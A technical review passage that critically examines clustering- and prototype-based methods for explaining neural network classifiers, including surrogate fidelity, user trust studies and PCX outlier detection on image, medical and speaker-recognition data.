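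The strength of this argument depends on how much accuracy the cluster classifier loses. On MNIST the best cluster classifier makes 51 more mistakes in 10,000 images than the network, and Yeganejou reasonably calls the difference very small. On Fashion-MNIST it makes 480 more, and he acknowledges a trade-off. For CIFAR-10 he blames the low accuracy on the network, not on the fuzzy classifier. The network does account for most of the gap between this accuracy and the best published result at the time, 98.53%, but the classifier with ten clusters still makes 663 more mistakes than the network.

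Later versions were more accurate. In *DCNFIS*, Yeganejou, Honari and colleagues (2023) list accuracies of 99.55% on MNIST, 92.03% on Fashion-MNIST and 91.87% on CIFAR-10 for the Gustafson-Kessel system of the 2019 and 2020 papers. They say this system still clearly lost some accuracy in exchange for being easier to interpret. They wanted to avoid that loss in their new system, which trains the fuzzy classifier together with the network.

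The argument depends equally on whether people understand the cluster classifier better, and Yeganejou's thesis includes no measurements of this. Interpretability was one of his six research questions, but he considered formal experiments on it beyond the scope of the study and offered the MNIST examples as a demonstration instead. In 2023 Yeganejou and colleagues still listed user studies as future work. By then they had also found that a medoid represents a class poorly when the class combines several different kinds of thing.

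## A surrogate made of clusters at several layers

Yeganejou clustered the activations of one layer and did not measure how often his clusters gave the same classification as the network. Liu and Arık (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks using Unsupervised Clustering*, clustered the activations of several layers, combined the clusters into a surrogate and measured its fidelity to the network. They also tested the explanations with people, which Yeganejou had left for future work.

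Early layers of an image network respond mostly to colours and simple shapes, and later layers to whole objects. People use both when they compare pictures, so Liu and Arık wanted an explanation that does too. They clustered the training data separately at each chosen layer, made a prediction from each layer's clusters, and averaged the predictions.

### Deep embedded clustering

For CIFAR-10, Liu and Arık used a ResNet-56, a standard image classifier with 56 layers, and recorded its activations at four depths. An image produces 16,384 numbers at each of the first two depths, 8,192 at the third and 4,096 at the fourth. At each depth, they compressed these numbers to 20 dimensions and grouped the results into 15 clusters. They did both with deep embedded clustering, which Xie, Girshick and Farhadi (2015) introduced in *Unsupervised Deep Embedding for Clustering Analysis*.

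Fuzzy c-means moves the centres and leaves the points where they are. Deep embedded clustering moves the points too, because it trains the network that does the compressing:

1. Train an autoencoder, which has two parts. The encoder compresses the activations to 20 numbers, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from them. Then discard the decoder.
2. Run k-means on the compressed points to get starting centres.
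3. Compute each point's membership in each cluster from its distances to the centres.
4. Compute a target for each membership, usually a more decisive version of it.
5. Adjust the encoder and the centres so that the memberships move towards their targets, and go back to step 3. Xie and colleagues stop when fewer than 0.1% of the points change cluster.

The formula for membership comes from Student's t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal one. For a compressed point $z_i$ and a centre $\mu_j$ it is

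$$q_{ij} = \frac{\left(1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_j \rVert^2/\alpha\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}{\sum_{l}\left(1 + \lVert z_i - \mu_l \rVert^2/\alpha\right)^{-(\alpha+1)/2}}.$$

The degrees of freedom, $\alpha$, control how quickly membership falls with distance. Xie and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1, which makes the numerator $1/(1 + d^2)$, where $d$ is the distance to the centre. Liu and Arık set it to 100 because they wanted each input to belong to few clusters. Suppose an image has squared distances of 20 and 30 to two centres, and all the others are much farther away. Its memberships in those two clusters are about 0.60 and 0.40 with $\alpha = 1$, and 0.98 and 0.02 with $\alpha = 100$. At 100 the formula is already close to a Gaussian mixture of equally weighted clouds with a standard deviation of 1.

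Liu and Arık also rescaled the compressed points to lie on a sphere of radius 8, so that distances at different layers would be comparable. No two points on this sphere can be more than 16 apart, which limits how far an odd image can be from the others. The memberships don't show that an image is odd either, since they add up to one for every image.

The targets in step 4 come from squaring the memberships and dividing by the size of each cluster:

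$$p_{ij} = \frac{q_{ij}^2/f_j}{\sum_l q_{il}^2/f_l}, \qquad f_j = \sum_i q_{ij}.$$

With two clusters of equal size, memberships of 0.7 and 0.3 have targets of 0.84 and 0.16. If the first cluster is three times as large as the second, the targets are 0.64 and 0.36. Dividing by size therefore keeps a big cluster from absorbing its neighbours. Step 5 then reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\sum_i \sum_j p_{ij} \log(p_{ij}/q_{ij})$, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

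Xie and colleagues tested the method directly on data, without a classifier. They made as many clusters as there were classes and matched each cluster to a class in the way that gave the highest accuracy. On MNIST, k-means on the pixels put 53.49% of the digits in the right cluster, and deep embedded clustering put 84.30%. With the encoder frozen after step 1, the figure was 79.82%, so most of the gain came from the compression and the rest from moving the points. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Unsupervised Deep Learning Method for Clustering KAGRA O3GK Transient Noise Data* (2026) applies it to bursts of noise in a gravitational-wave detector.

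Training pulls points towards the clusters they already fit best, so tight, well-separated groups in the 20 dimensions are weak evidence that the classifier's own activations were separated. As in Yeganejou's system, compression can also discard differences that matter to the later layers. The encoder is also a neural network, no easier to interpret than the one it helps to explain. These problems make it more important to check the surrogate's answers directly than it was for clusters of raw activations.

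### From memberships to a prediction

Once the clusters are fixed, Liu and Arık look up the share of each class among the training examples in each cluster. The prediction at one layer is the average of these shares, weighted by the input's memberships:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j} p(y \mid \text{cluster } j)\; p(\text{cluster } j \mid x).$$

Suppose an image has a membership of 0.7 in a cluster where 90% of the training images are cats, and 0.3 in a cluster where 20% are cats. The layer's probability for "cat" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The full surrogate averages the four layers' probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average. The layers normally count equally, but a user can give more weight to the early or late ones.

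Clusters other than the nearest can therefore change the answer, as they can in Setnes and Babuška's method but not in Yeganejou's. With $\alpha$ at 100, though, memberships should rarely be spread evenly enough for this to happen.

### Fidelity on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

On the CIFAR-10 test images, the network had an accuracy of 0.869 and the surrogate 0.845, with a fidelity of 0.923. Out of 10,000 images, the network gets 1,310 wrong, and the two classifiers disagree on about 770. These figures imply that the surrogate gives the same wrong answer as the network on 60% to 80% of the network's mistakes, and matches 94% to 97% of its correct answers. The clusters therefore capture much of how this network goes wrong, but an explanation of a mistake is less reliable than the overall fidelity of 92% suggests.

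Liu and Arık don't report the fidelity of each layer separately, but the last layer probably determines most of the surrogate's predictions. If an early cluster collects greenish pictures of every kind, each class makes up perhaps 5% to 20% of it, and averaging in these shares seldom changes which class comes first. On the training images the surrogate reached an accuracy and a fidelity of 1.0, which would be hard to explain unless the late clusters separated the classes almost perfectly. The network must therefore have fitted its training images almost perfectly, though it misclassified 13% of new ones. Class shares counted on the training images will therefore make the surrogate overconfident on new images.

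The second, harder test used CIFAR-100, which has 100 fine classes grouped into 20 coarse ones. The network, a ResNet first trained on the larger ImageNet collection, learned only the coarse labels. The network's accuracy was 0.59. The surrogate's accuracy was 0.51 and its fidelity was 0.61.

The surrogate gives a different answer from the network on 39 images in 100, so its clusters cannot explain the network's answers on those images. Given the two accuracies, fidelity could have been as high as 0.92. But two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated mistakes would agree on only about 31 images in 100, so the surrogate captures some of the network's behaviour. Agreement is lowest on the images that the network gets wrong, where the surrogate repeats the same wrong answer on between 10 and 25 of every 41.

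A user could partly protect against this by running both models and discarding the explanation whenever they disagree. That would leave four in ten images, probably the difficult ones, without an explanation. Liu and Arık do not say how many clusters they used on CIFAR-100, so it's hard to tell whether more would have helped.

### What early and late layers grouped together

Liu and Arık show what a cluster represents by displaying the training images nearest its centre. At the earliest of the four depths, the clusters group images by colour and rough outline and mix the classes freely. One contains a cat and a frog with similar outlines in similar greyish-green pictures. At the last depth, most clusters contain a single class, and some cover only part of a class. For example, the "horse" class includes whole animals and close-ups of heads, but the horse clusters on display contain only bodies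 facing one way.

That last observation is the most interesting, because nobody gave the network labels for which way a horse faces. But the number of clusters limits how many such subgroups can appear. With 15 clusters and ten classes, only five clusters remain for dividing classes further if each class has at least one to itself. Some real subgroups will have no cluster of their own, and the analyst's choice of 15 affects which ones appear.

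Liu and Arık also use the compressed spaces to find examples that explain single predictions. For a test image, they pick the training images with the smallest weighted sum of distances across the layers. When early layers get most of the weight, the examples match in colour and shape but often come from other classes. When late layers do, the examples have the right class but may look nothing like the test image. They preferred equal weights, which gave a compromise. The search doesn't use cluster memberships directly, so clustering affects it only through the encoder, and plain nearest neighbours in the network's activations might work as well.

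The similarity study was meant to answer it. In each of 316 trials, one of 18 users saw a CIFAR-100 test image with 12 training images and picked the one most similar to it. Three of the 12 came from each of four sources:

| Source of the training images | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| The ten most similar by Liu and Arık's method | 130 |
| The ten nearest neighbours in the network's last features | 56 |
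| All images whose coarse class matches the network's prediction | 13 |
| All images of the test image's true fine class | 117 |

The method clearly beat plain nearest neighbours, 130 to 56. Its 130 to 117 lead over random images of the true fine class is much less certain, since a gap at least that large would occur more than 40% of the time if the two were equally good. Matching those images is still impressive, because the network never saw the fine labels.

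But the comparison with nearest neighbours changed both the method and the layers. Liu and Arık clustered activations from several layers, including early ones that respond to colour, whereas the nearest neighbours came only from the features just before the output. A nearest-neighbour search through the raw activations of the same several layers would have shown how much the clustering added.

The users' preference for the method's images shows that the method agrees with human judgments of visual similarity, but it does not show that those images had anything to do with the network's decision. Only closeness in the last features ensures similar class scores. An image that matches only in an early layer may look much more similar to a person and still be classified differently. Liu and Arık themselves say that people need not agree with the network's notion of similarity.

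### Trust in predictions about tiles

The other user study used 1,344 photographs of magnetic tiles, some without defects and some with one of five types of defect. Liu and Arık trained a network to classify tiles only as "defective" or "not defective", and it reached an accuracy of 0.94. In 419 trials, 16 users saw a tile, the network's prediction and three training images offered as supporting evidence, without their labels. They rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 5. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

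| Source of the three supporting images | Mean trust |
|---|---|
| Ten most similar by the method, only those whose label matches the prediction | 3.91 ± 0.24 |
| Ten most similar by the method | 3.67 ± 0.23 |
| Random images whose label matches the prediction | 3.01 ± 0.22 |
| Random images with the test tile's true type | 2.95 ± 0.27 |
| Random images | 2.59 ± 0.26 |

Similar-looking images raised trust by about one point over random ones, whether or not the images were also filtered by label. Random images of exactly the right type did no better than random images from the predicted class. Users seem to have responded more to resemblance than to relevance. The study had no condition without supporting images, so part of the gap may come from irrelevant examples lowering trust rather than good ones raising it.

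Liu and Arık hold that examples should be judged by whether they make people more inclined to accept the prediction, even if it is wrong, so by their standard a higher score is a good result. This view has some merit when the network is accurate. An inspector who rejects 30% of its predictions at random would be right on about 68% of the tiles, while one who accepts everything would be right on 94%. But an inspector who accepts everything contributes nothing, because the person and the explanation are there to catch the other 6%. For that, trust has to rise more for correct predictions than for wrong ones. Liu and Arık did not separate the two. At 94% accuracy, random sampling would have produced only about 25 trials with a wrong prediction, spread over five conditions, so their study could hardly have shown whether trust rose more for correct predictions.

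Research that does separate them gives reason for concern. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies with 50 participants each on four kinds of visual explanation. Two of these, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, justify a prediction by matching parts of the image to patches of training images. Participants saw predictions about bird species with the names hidden, so they had to rely on the explanation. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With ProtoTree, the figures were 66.0% and 62.8%. When they had to pick the correct prediction from four, each shown with its explanation, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

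Kim and colleagues also asked participants how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with the model's own similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that people are unreliable when they rate vague ideas on a fine scale, and that the study hid the activation values these models use. These objections weaken the similarity ratings more than the count of wrong predictions that participants believed. But because the names were hidden, there was nothing useful to show a control group, so the studies can't show how much of that belief came from the explanations and how much from a general inclination to say yes.

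Whole training images can mislead in the same way. In the experiments in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), users saw a photograph, the network's answer and some supporting examples, then accepted or rejected the answer. For bird species, examples from the predicted class led users to accept wrong answers up to 81.5% of the time. The nearest images of the wrong species look very much like the bird in the photograph, which is usually why the network made the mistake.

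Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tried to remedy this by taking one example from each of the network's five most probable classes. In a study with 60 users, their accuracy at accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones was 64.58%, compared with 54.55% when all five examples came from the top class. Liu and Arık instead recommend keeping only examples that share the predicted label, because the network is not always accurate. This filter got the highest trust score of all, but it removes the images most likely to reveal a mistake.

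Later work mostly supports the distinction between trust and good judgement. According to the review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), explanations by rules and by examples often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones, though user studies in general have given inconsistent results. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people handled wrong predictions best under the conditions they trusted least.

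A better measure is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people answered a question before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the two answers differed, they switched 48% of the time if the AI was right and 34% if it was wrong. The explanations were texts, charts and highlights rather than training examples, but the same measure would have worked for the tiles.

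The experiment in *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) comes closest to the situation of Liu and Arık's users. Its 59 participants judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If the AI ignores the background, the backgrounds of these pictures should vary. If all five share the original picture's background, the AI may be relying on something irrelevant. An instruction video had warned participants that if the pictures were too similar, the AI might not cope with other images.

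Participants rated the AI higher when the pictures were alike in ways that matter. For example, they rated it 60.1 out of 100 when the person's distance from the tracks stayed the same and 48.5 when it varied. They rated it 55.0 when the background stayed the same and 53.6 when it varied, a difference that could be due to chance. Forty of the 59 participants showed no clear preference about the background, 14 preferred the repeated one and five preferred the varied one. So if the tile network had learned to rely on lighting, examples with the same lighting would probably have looked like good evidence to most users. The method's early layers would tend to supply such examples because they match colour and shape.

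### Paths from layer to layer

Because the surrogate averages the layers, it uses an image's early and late clusters separately and doesn't record which early clusters tend to lead to which late ones. *PathFinder* (İrsoy and Alpaydın, 2022) keeps this information. It runs ordinary k-means at each layer, so every image has exactly one cluster per layer, and the sequence of clusters is the image's path. A Sankey diagram shows how many training images go from each cluster to each cluster in the next layer, with the width of each band proportional to the number of images. The last column contains the network's classes.

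Their MNIST network has three hidden layers and a test accuracy of 99.25%. They skipped the first layer, where they expected only basic image filters, and used 30 clusters at the second and 15 at the third. Four paths account for 97.3% of the zeros. They start in four different clusters at the second layer, each with between 22% and 27% of the zeros, and all pass through the same cluster at the third. The average images of the four starting clusters show four styles of writing a zero. The network still seems to keep the styles apart at the second layer and to have largely merged them by the third. Most other digits have two or three main paths.

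However, the number of paths depends partly on the settings. Thirty clusters for ten digits is an average of three per digit, so one would expect about two to four "ways of being" each digit even if handwriting varied smoothly with no distinct styles. İrsoy and Alpaydın recommend erring on the side of too many clusters, and accept that this may split groups unnecessarily. Repeating the analysis with 20 and 60 clusters would show whether the four kinds of zero persist.

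Thin bands in the diagram are also useful because they can reveal unusual images. A few images that the network classifies as 0 pass through a third-layer cluster made up almost entirely of 6s, a path with a coverage of 0.14%. İrsoy and Alpaydın treat such images as outliers, and the examples they print look badly written. They did not test whether images on rare paths are misclassified more often. This would have been easy to check and would have made the paths a practical warning of possible errors.

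They also applied the method to a network that reads pen strokes one step at a time, with time steps in place of layers. The digits 2, 3 and 7 begin in the same cluster because all three start with a similar curve at the top. Once the stroke has gone far enough down, the 7s move to another cluster, while the 2s and 3s stay together for a few more steps before separating. The path shows when the network's internal state begins to distinguish the digits, which clustering the final activations could not show. But a band shows only that the same examples fall into two clusters in succession, not which part of the activations separates the clusters.

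### A tree of clusters in a speaker-recognition network

Clusters can also be related within one layer, if small groups sit inside larger ones. Xu, Wang and Plumbley (2026), in *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition*, looked for such a hierarchy in a network trained to recognise people by their voices. They passed recordings of 40 speakers through the network and took the activations of the layer before the output. They then built the hierarchy with single-linkage clustering, which starts with every recording as its own cluster and repeatedly joins the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, until only one remains. This method doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance, but a chain of in-between recordings can join two groups that are otherwise far apart.

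To name the clusters, Xu and colleagues compared them with known facts about the speakers. The match between a class $c$ and a cluster $h$ is the smaller of two shares, the share of the cluster that belongs to the class and the share of the class that the cluster contains:

$$L(c,h) = \frac{|c \cap h|}{\max(|c|, |h|)}.$$

If 90% of the recordings in a cluster are British but the cluster contains only 60% of all British recordings, the score is 0.6, and the reader knows that the problem is the missing 40%. The more common F-score would be 0.72, which can't be read as a share of the recordings.

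The first big split in the tree separated men from women, with only 1% or 2% of the recordings on the wrong side, although the network's training used no gender labels. Further down, the clusters matched combinations of nationality and gender, some much better than others. The cluster named "USA and male" was 65% American men, and the one named "UK and male" was 59% British men, so the names in the diagram make the groups seem more uniform than they are.

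The follow-up paper, *Interpreting hierarchical organisation of speaker embeddings* (2026), calculates overall scores by taking the best F-score that any cluster in the tree achieves for each class, then averaging these scores weighted by class size. The overall scores are 0.9997 for gender, 0.9754 for individual speakers, 0.7710 for nationality and 0.8316 for nationality combined with gender.

The gender result is hard to doubt, but the nationality score is less impressive than it looks. The 40 speakers fall into 13 combinations of nationality and gender, about three speakers each, and picking the best of thousands of clusters guarantees respectable scores. If a nationality has two speakers with equally many recordings, a cluster with only one of them scores 0.67, as does a cluster of all 40 speakers for a nationality that makes up half the recordings. Xu and colleagues suggest that the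 clusters of Irish, British and Canadian men merge because of the countries' historical and linguistic ties, but with so few speakers, a chance likeness between two or three voices could have the same effect. Shuffling the nationalities among speakers of the same gender and recomputing the score would show how much of the 0.77 comes from accents and how much from the network recognising individual people.

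## Gaussian mixtures fitted to activations and to relevance scores

The methods so far clustered whole activation vectors or compressed versions of them. Stano, Benesova and Marták (2020), in *Explaining Predictions of Deep Neural Classifier via Activation Analysis*, instead analyzed hidden units one at a time. They wanted to show a doctor the earlier scans that a network had processed most similarly to a new scan. A network for three-dimensional scans can have hundreds of thousands of units, and comparing all their activations directly would be slow, so they used a Gaussian mixture to encode each activation as two bits.

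### Two bits per unit

The method treats each class separately:

1. Pass all the training images of the class through the trained network and record the activations of every unit at the chosen layers.
2. For each unit, fit a mixture of two bell curves to its activations. Stano and colleagues chose two because the histograms they examined had at most two peaks. Each curve has a weight, a mean and a variance, so six numbers describe the unit.
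3. Drop any curve whose peak is too low compared with the average peak over all units. Its bit is always 0.
4. For a new image, take the network's predicted class and compare each activation $v$ with that class's curves. The bit for curve $t$ is 1 if $\mu_t - \sigma_t^2 \le v \le \mu_t + \sigma_t^2$, and 0 otherwise.
5. Join all the bits into one code. Find the labelled images whose codes differ from it in the fewest positions (the Hamming distance), and show them beside the prediction.

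Suppose a unit has curves with means 1 and 4, each with a variance of 0.5. An activation of 1.3 becomes 10, and 3.8 becomes 01. Activations of 2.5 and 40 both become 00 because neither is near a mean. The code therefore doesn't distinguish a value between the two groups from one far outside both. A very unusual image would probably produce many zeros, and Stano and colleagues suggest extending the method to detect such images, but did not try this.

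The interval in step 4 has the variance as its half-width, which is odd unless the formula is a misprint. One would expect the standard deviation, which gives an interval that covers 68% of any bell curve. With the variance, the interval covers 95% of a curve whose standard deviation is 2, but only 8% of one whose standard deviation is 0.1. Step 3 makes this worse because narrow curves have the highest peaks, so the curves that survive tend to have the intervals that cover the least.

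### Planted textures in brain scans

To test the retrieval, Stano and colleagues needed subgroups with known members within each class, so they made two data sets. They took brain scans of people without dementia, one per person, and added an artificial texture to a chosen region of each, such as a chessboard pattern in part of the frontal lobe. Each class had two kinds of textured scan in one data set and four in the other. Each class had 361 images. The network learned only the two classes, and it classified 144 of the 145 test images correctly in both data sets.

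The retrieval score gives half a point if the most similar image comes from the right subgroup, a quarter if the next one does, and so on. If the subgroups were equally large, picking images of the right class at random would score about 0.50 with two subgroups and 0.25 with four.

| Layer | Two subgroups, class 0 | Two subgroups, class 1 | Four subgroups, class 0 | Four subgroups, class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
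| Second convolutional layer | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Fourth convolutional layer | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Sixth convolutional layer | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

All the scores are well above chance, so the codes retain information about subgroups that nobody labelled for the network. Stano and colleagues conclude that deeper layers work better, but this holds only for the data set with four subgroups. They did not compare the codes with plain distances between activations, so it's unclear how much accuracy the two bits lose. Three of the spreads printed beside the scores are about 0.31, which is too large to be the standard deviation of scores between 0 and 1 with means above 0.9.

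They think the results with four subgroups were weaker because the network had learned similar activations for different textures. To check this, they made a heat map of relevance scores for one training image from each subgroup. A subgroup's codes usually formed a distinct cluster when the relevance fell on the planted texture, but the clusters overlapped when the relevance was scattered over other parts of the brain. Although one image per subgroup is weak evidence, they then assumed that clustering the heat maps would produce much the same groups as clustering the codes. Later experiments on other networks make that assumption doubtful.

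### What is present and what counts

A unit can respond strongly to an input and still contribute nothing to a class score. For example, the last hidden layer might have three units that respond to grass, stripes and whiskers, with weights of 0, 5 and 5 for the class "tiger". As before, each unit's relevance is its weight times its activation.

| Image | Activations (grass, stripes, whiskers) | Relevance for "tiger" | Class score |
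|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 1, 0.2 | 0, 5, 1 | 6 |
| B | 10, 0.2, 1 | 0, 1, 5 | 6 |
| C | 0, 1, 0.2 | 0, 5, 1 | 6 |

In the space of activations, A is 1.1 away from B and 10 away from C, so a clustering would group A with B, the other picture with grass. In the space of relevance scores, A is 5.7 away from B and coincides with C. The grass had no effect on the score, and the network scored A and C as tigers mainly because of their stripes and B mainly because of its whiskers.

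Clustering the activations is still a sensible way to find which images the network represents similarly. The grass unit may also have a large weight for another class, such as "cow", and the relevance scores for that class would then look quite different. But an explanation of why the network predicted "tiger" should not group images by grass.

### Prototypes made from relevance scores

Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, built their explanations on relevance scores for this reason. Their method, prototypical concept-based explanations or PCX, has five steps:

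1. For every training image of a class, compute how relevant each feature map at a chosen layer was to the score for that class, adding up the relevance over all positions in the map.
2. Divide these numbers by the sum of their absolute values, so that they can be read as shares.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the resulting vectors, with a separate mixture for each class. The mean of each bell-shaped cloud is a prototype, and the training image closest to it serves as its picture.
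4. For a new prediction, compute the same kind of vector and find the cloud with the highest density at that point.
5. Subtract the prototype from the vector. Positive differences mark feature maps that contributed more than usual, and negative ones mark those that contributed less.

Dreyer and colleagues interpret each feature map by displaying image patches for which it was most relevant. In one example, a picture of a flamingo is closest to the prototype for flamingos standing in water, but the classifier relied more on water and less on red than it does for that prototype.

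Step 2 discards the strength of the evidence. Relevance scores of 5 and 1 become the same vector as scores of 0.5 and 0.1, so a weak prediction can look as typical as a strong one.

Dreyer and colleagues compared relevance scores with activations on three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took eight related species at a time, such as eight kinds of cat, computed eight prototypes, and measured how often new images were assigned to the prototype of the right species. Guessing would give 12.5%. They also measured how well an image's likelihood separated these species from five others in the same family. They reported this as an AUC, the chance that a random image of the eight species has a higher likelihood than a random image of the other five, so guessing would give 50%. Each cell gives the results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0,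 averaged over layers.

| Clustered numbers and method | Right species (%) | Outsiders detected (AUC, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores, Gaussian mixture | 56.4, 66.5, 71.3 | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 |
| Relevance scores, k-means | 55.7, 62.8, 66.9 | 69.0, 76.7, 77.6 |
| Highest activation in each map, Gaussian mixture | 27.5, 39.5, 36.1 | 54.3, 57.7, 57.3 |
| Average activation in each map, Gaussian mixture | 24.8, 41.6, 36.1 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 |

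The choice of data to cluster affected the results far more than the choice of clustering method. Clustering relevance scores placed 25 to 35 percentage points more images with the right species than clustering the better kind of activation did, while the Gaussian mixture gained only one to four points over k-means.

The comparison may favour relevance scores, though. Each relevance score is calculated from the output for a particular class, so the vectors for "lion" and "tiger" differ partly because the network has different weights for the two classes, even where the activations are the same. Comparing subgroups within a single class, like the planted textures in the brain scans, would have been a fairer test.

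Another test removed feature maps in order of their importance in the nearest prototype and measured how much the class score fell. Relevance scores again did slightly better, with 12.2, 14.2 and 7.4 on the three networks, against 11.9, 12.5 and 6.3 for the highest activations. Prototypes made from activations were more stable when the training images changed. On VGG-16, their average similarity across subsets of the data was 99.3%, compared with 91.7% for prototypes made from relevance scores.

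### Likelihood as a measure of typicality

As the mixture example with two distant clouds showed, a point can belong to one cloud with a probability near 1 without resembling either. PCX avoids this by also reporting the likelihood of the whole vector $\nu$ under the mixture for class $k$:

$$L^k(\nu) = \log \sum_i \lambda_i^k\, \mathcal{N}(\nu;\, \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k),$$

where $\lambda_i^k$ is the weight of cloud $i$.

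Suppose a network's class "carton" has two prototypes, whose shares of relevance for box edges, printed text and cat fur are (0.6, 0.2, 0) and (0.2, 0.6, 0). Other feature maps supply the rest of the relevance and can be ignored here. Each prototype is the centre of a round Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two clouds have equal weights. A new image has the shares (0.3, 0.1, 0.5). Its probability of belonging to the first cloud is 0.9997, so in a table of memberships it would look like a clear case of a carton recognised by its edges.

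The new image's log-likelihood is −14.0. The value at either prototype is 3.5, and 99% of images drawn from such a mixture would have values above −2.2. The new image is therefore extremely unusual for this class, and subtracting the nearest prototype shows that the reason is its relevance for cat fur, which is 0.5 too high. Because the log-likelihood depends on the number of dimensions and the width of the clouds, the analyst must compare it with the values for ordinary training images of the same class and decide how low is too low.

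A prediction with a low likelihood can still be correct. Dreyer and colleagues show four examples of this, including an ostrich behind a fence and a stuffed eagle hanging in a room. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, give an example where the warning caught a mistake. They applied PCX to a network that finds cars in drone pictures of floods. The network mistook a window in a roof for a white car, and PCX marked the prediction as an outlier because a feature map for the side windows of white vehicles had contributed far more than in the nearest prototype. They don't report how many of the network's other mistakes PCX caught, or how many correct detections it marked as outliers.

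### Watermarks, cats and blur

Likelihood can miss a spurious feature that the network uses for most images of a class. Many ImageNet pictures of cartons carry a grey Chinese watermark, and Dreyer and colleagues found that it was the most characteristic feature of the carton prototype. Pictures with the watermark therefore count as typical cartons, and someone has to inspect the prototype itself to notice the problem.

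Rarer cues show up as outliers. The carton images with low likelihoods included a group of cats sitting in boxes, where features of the cats raised the score for "carton". The network was confident about these images, so its class probabilities could not be used to detect them. When Dreyer and colleagues increased the number of prototypes to eight, the cats got their own prototype. An extra prototype raises the likelihood of the images it covers, so the number of prototypes affects which images count as outliers.

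Using eight prototypes per class also revealed tigers labelled "tiger cat", white wolves recognised partly by a fence, and a group of blurred milk-can pictures for which the blur itself was relevant. These findings about the training data are useful, but they are examples picked out by inspection. Removing the watermark and measuring the change in the network's output would have tested the carton example directly.

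Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, added misleading cues to medical data so that they knew what the networks might have learned. They put timestamps on some images of the gut, brightened some chest X-rays and inserted static into some heart recordings, each time in only one class. They also studied cues that were already in the data, such as rulers beside skin lesions. Images with rulers formed a clear cluster in the relevance scores of hidden units but were scattered in the pixel heat maps, probably because a ruler can lie anywhere in the picture.

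They detected each cue with at least one method, but no method was best for all of them. When they looked for unusual hidden units, dominant cues such as the timestamps and the static did not clearly stand out. They recommend examining the prototypes in such cases, and the change in brightness was easy to see in the prototypes. They knew which cues to look for, so an analyst without that knowledge might do worse. They warn that unusual behaviour can be medically valid, so experts still have to judge each cluster.

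### Images from other data sets

Dreyer and colleagues tested likelihood more strictly by giving the networks images from unrelated data sets, such as textures and indoor scenes. The table shows AUC in per cent, averaged over three networks and four outside data sets. CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species. The first three methods are older detectors, which use, respectively, the highest class probability, a summary of all the class scores, and the distance between activations and class means.

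| Networks trained on | Highest probability | Energy (class scores) | Mahalanobis (activations) | Distance to PCX prototype | PCX likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 92.0 | 87.4 | 80.8 | 97.1 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.5 | 89.5 | 64.7 | 80.9 | 87.2 |
| ImageNet (50 classes) | 95.9 | 99.6 | 84.3 | 98.8 | 99.1 |

PCX is best on the bird data set and second to the energy method on the other two. The energy method's low average on the birds is due to one network, EfficientNet, but PCX still leads by 98.5 to 95.7 without it. PCX also beats the distance between activations by 14 to 23 points on all three data sets, which is further evidence for using relevance scores.

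However, these tests used only one prototype per class, so each "mixture" was a single Gaussian. They support using likelihood as a warning signal, but they did not test whether several prototypes per class describe a network's behaviour better than one. Plain distance to the prototype also scored within about a point of likelihood on birds and ImageNet, so the Gaussian's shape made little difference there.

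In one failure, the network classified a blurred indoor scene as a Windsor tie, and PCX rated the image as normal. Many training pictures of ties were blurred, and blur was relevant both to the prototype and to the new prediction, so the likelihood was high even though the prediction was wrong.

### Too many covariances

Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that their covariance estimates become unstable when there are few examples. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 feature maps, so the covariance matrix of one cloud has 131,328 distinct entries. CUB-200 has about 30 training images per species. Thirty points can vary around their mean in at most 29 directions, which leaves 483 directions with no measured variation, so the matrix has no inverse. Software usually adds a small constant to each variance to fix this, but the likelihood then depends heavily on the constant. PCX still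 did best on CUB-200, so a poor estimate can still rank images well. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) also warns that a cloud with a very small covariance may respond only to points that almost coincide with its mean.

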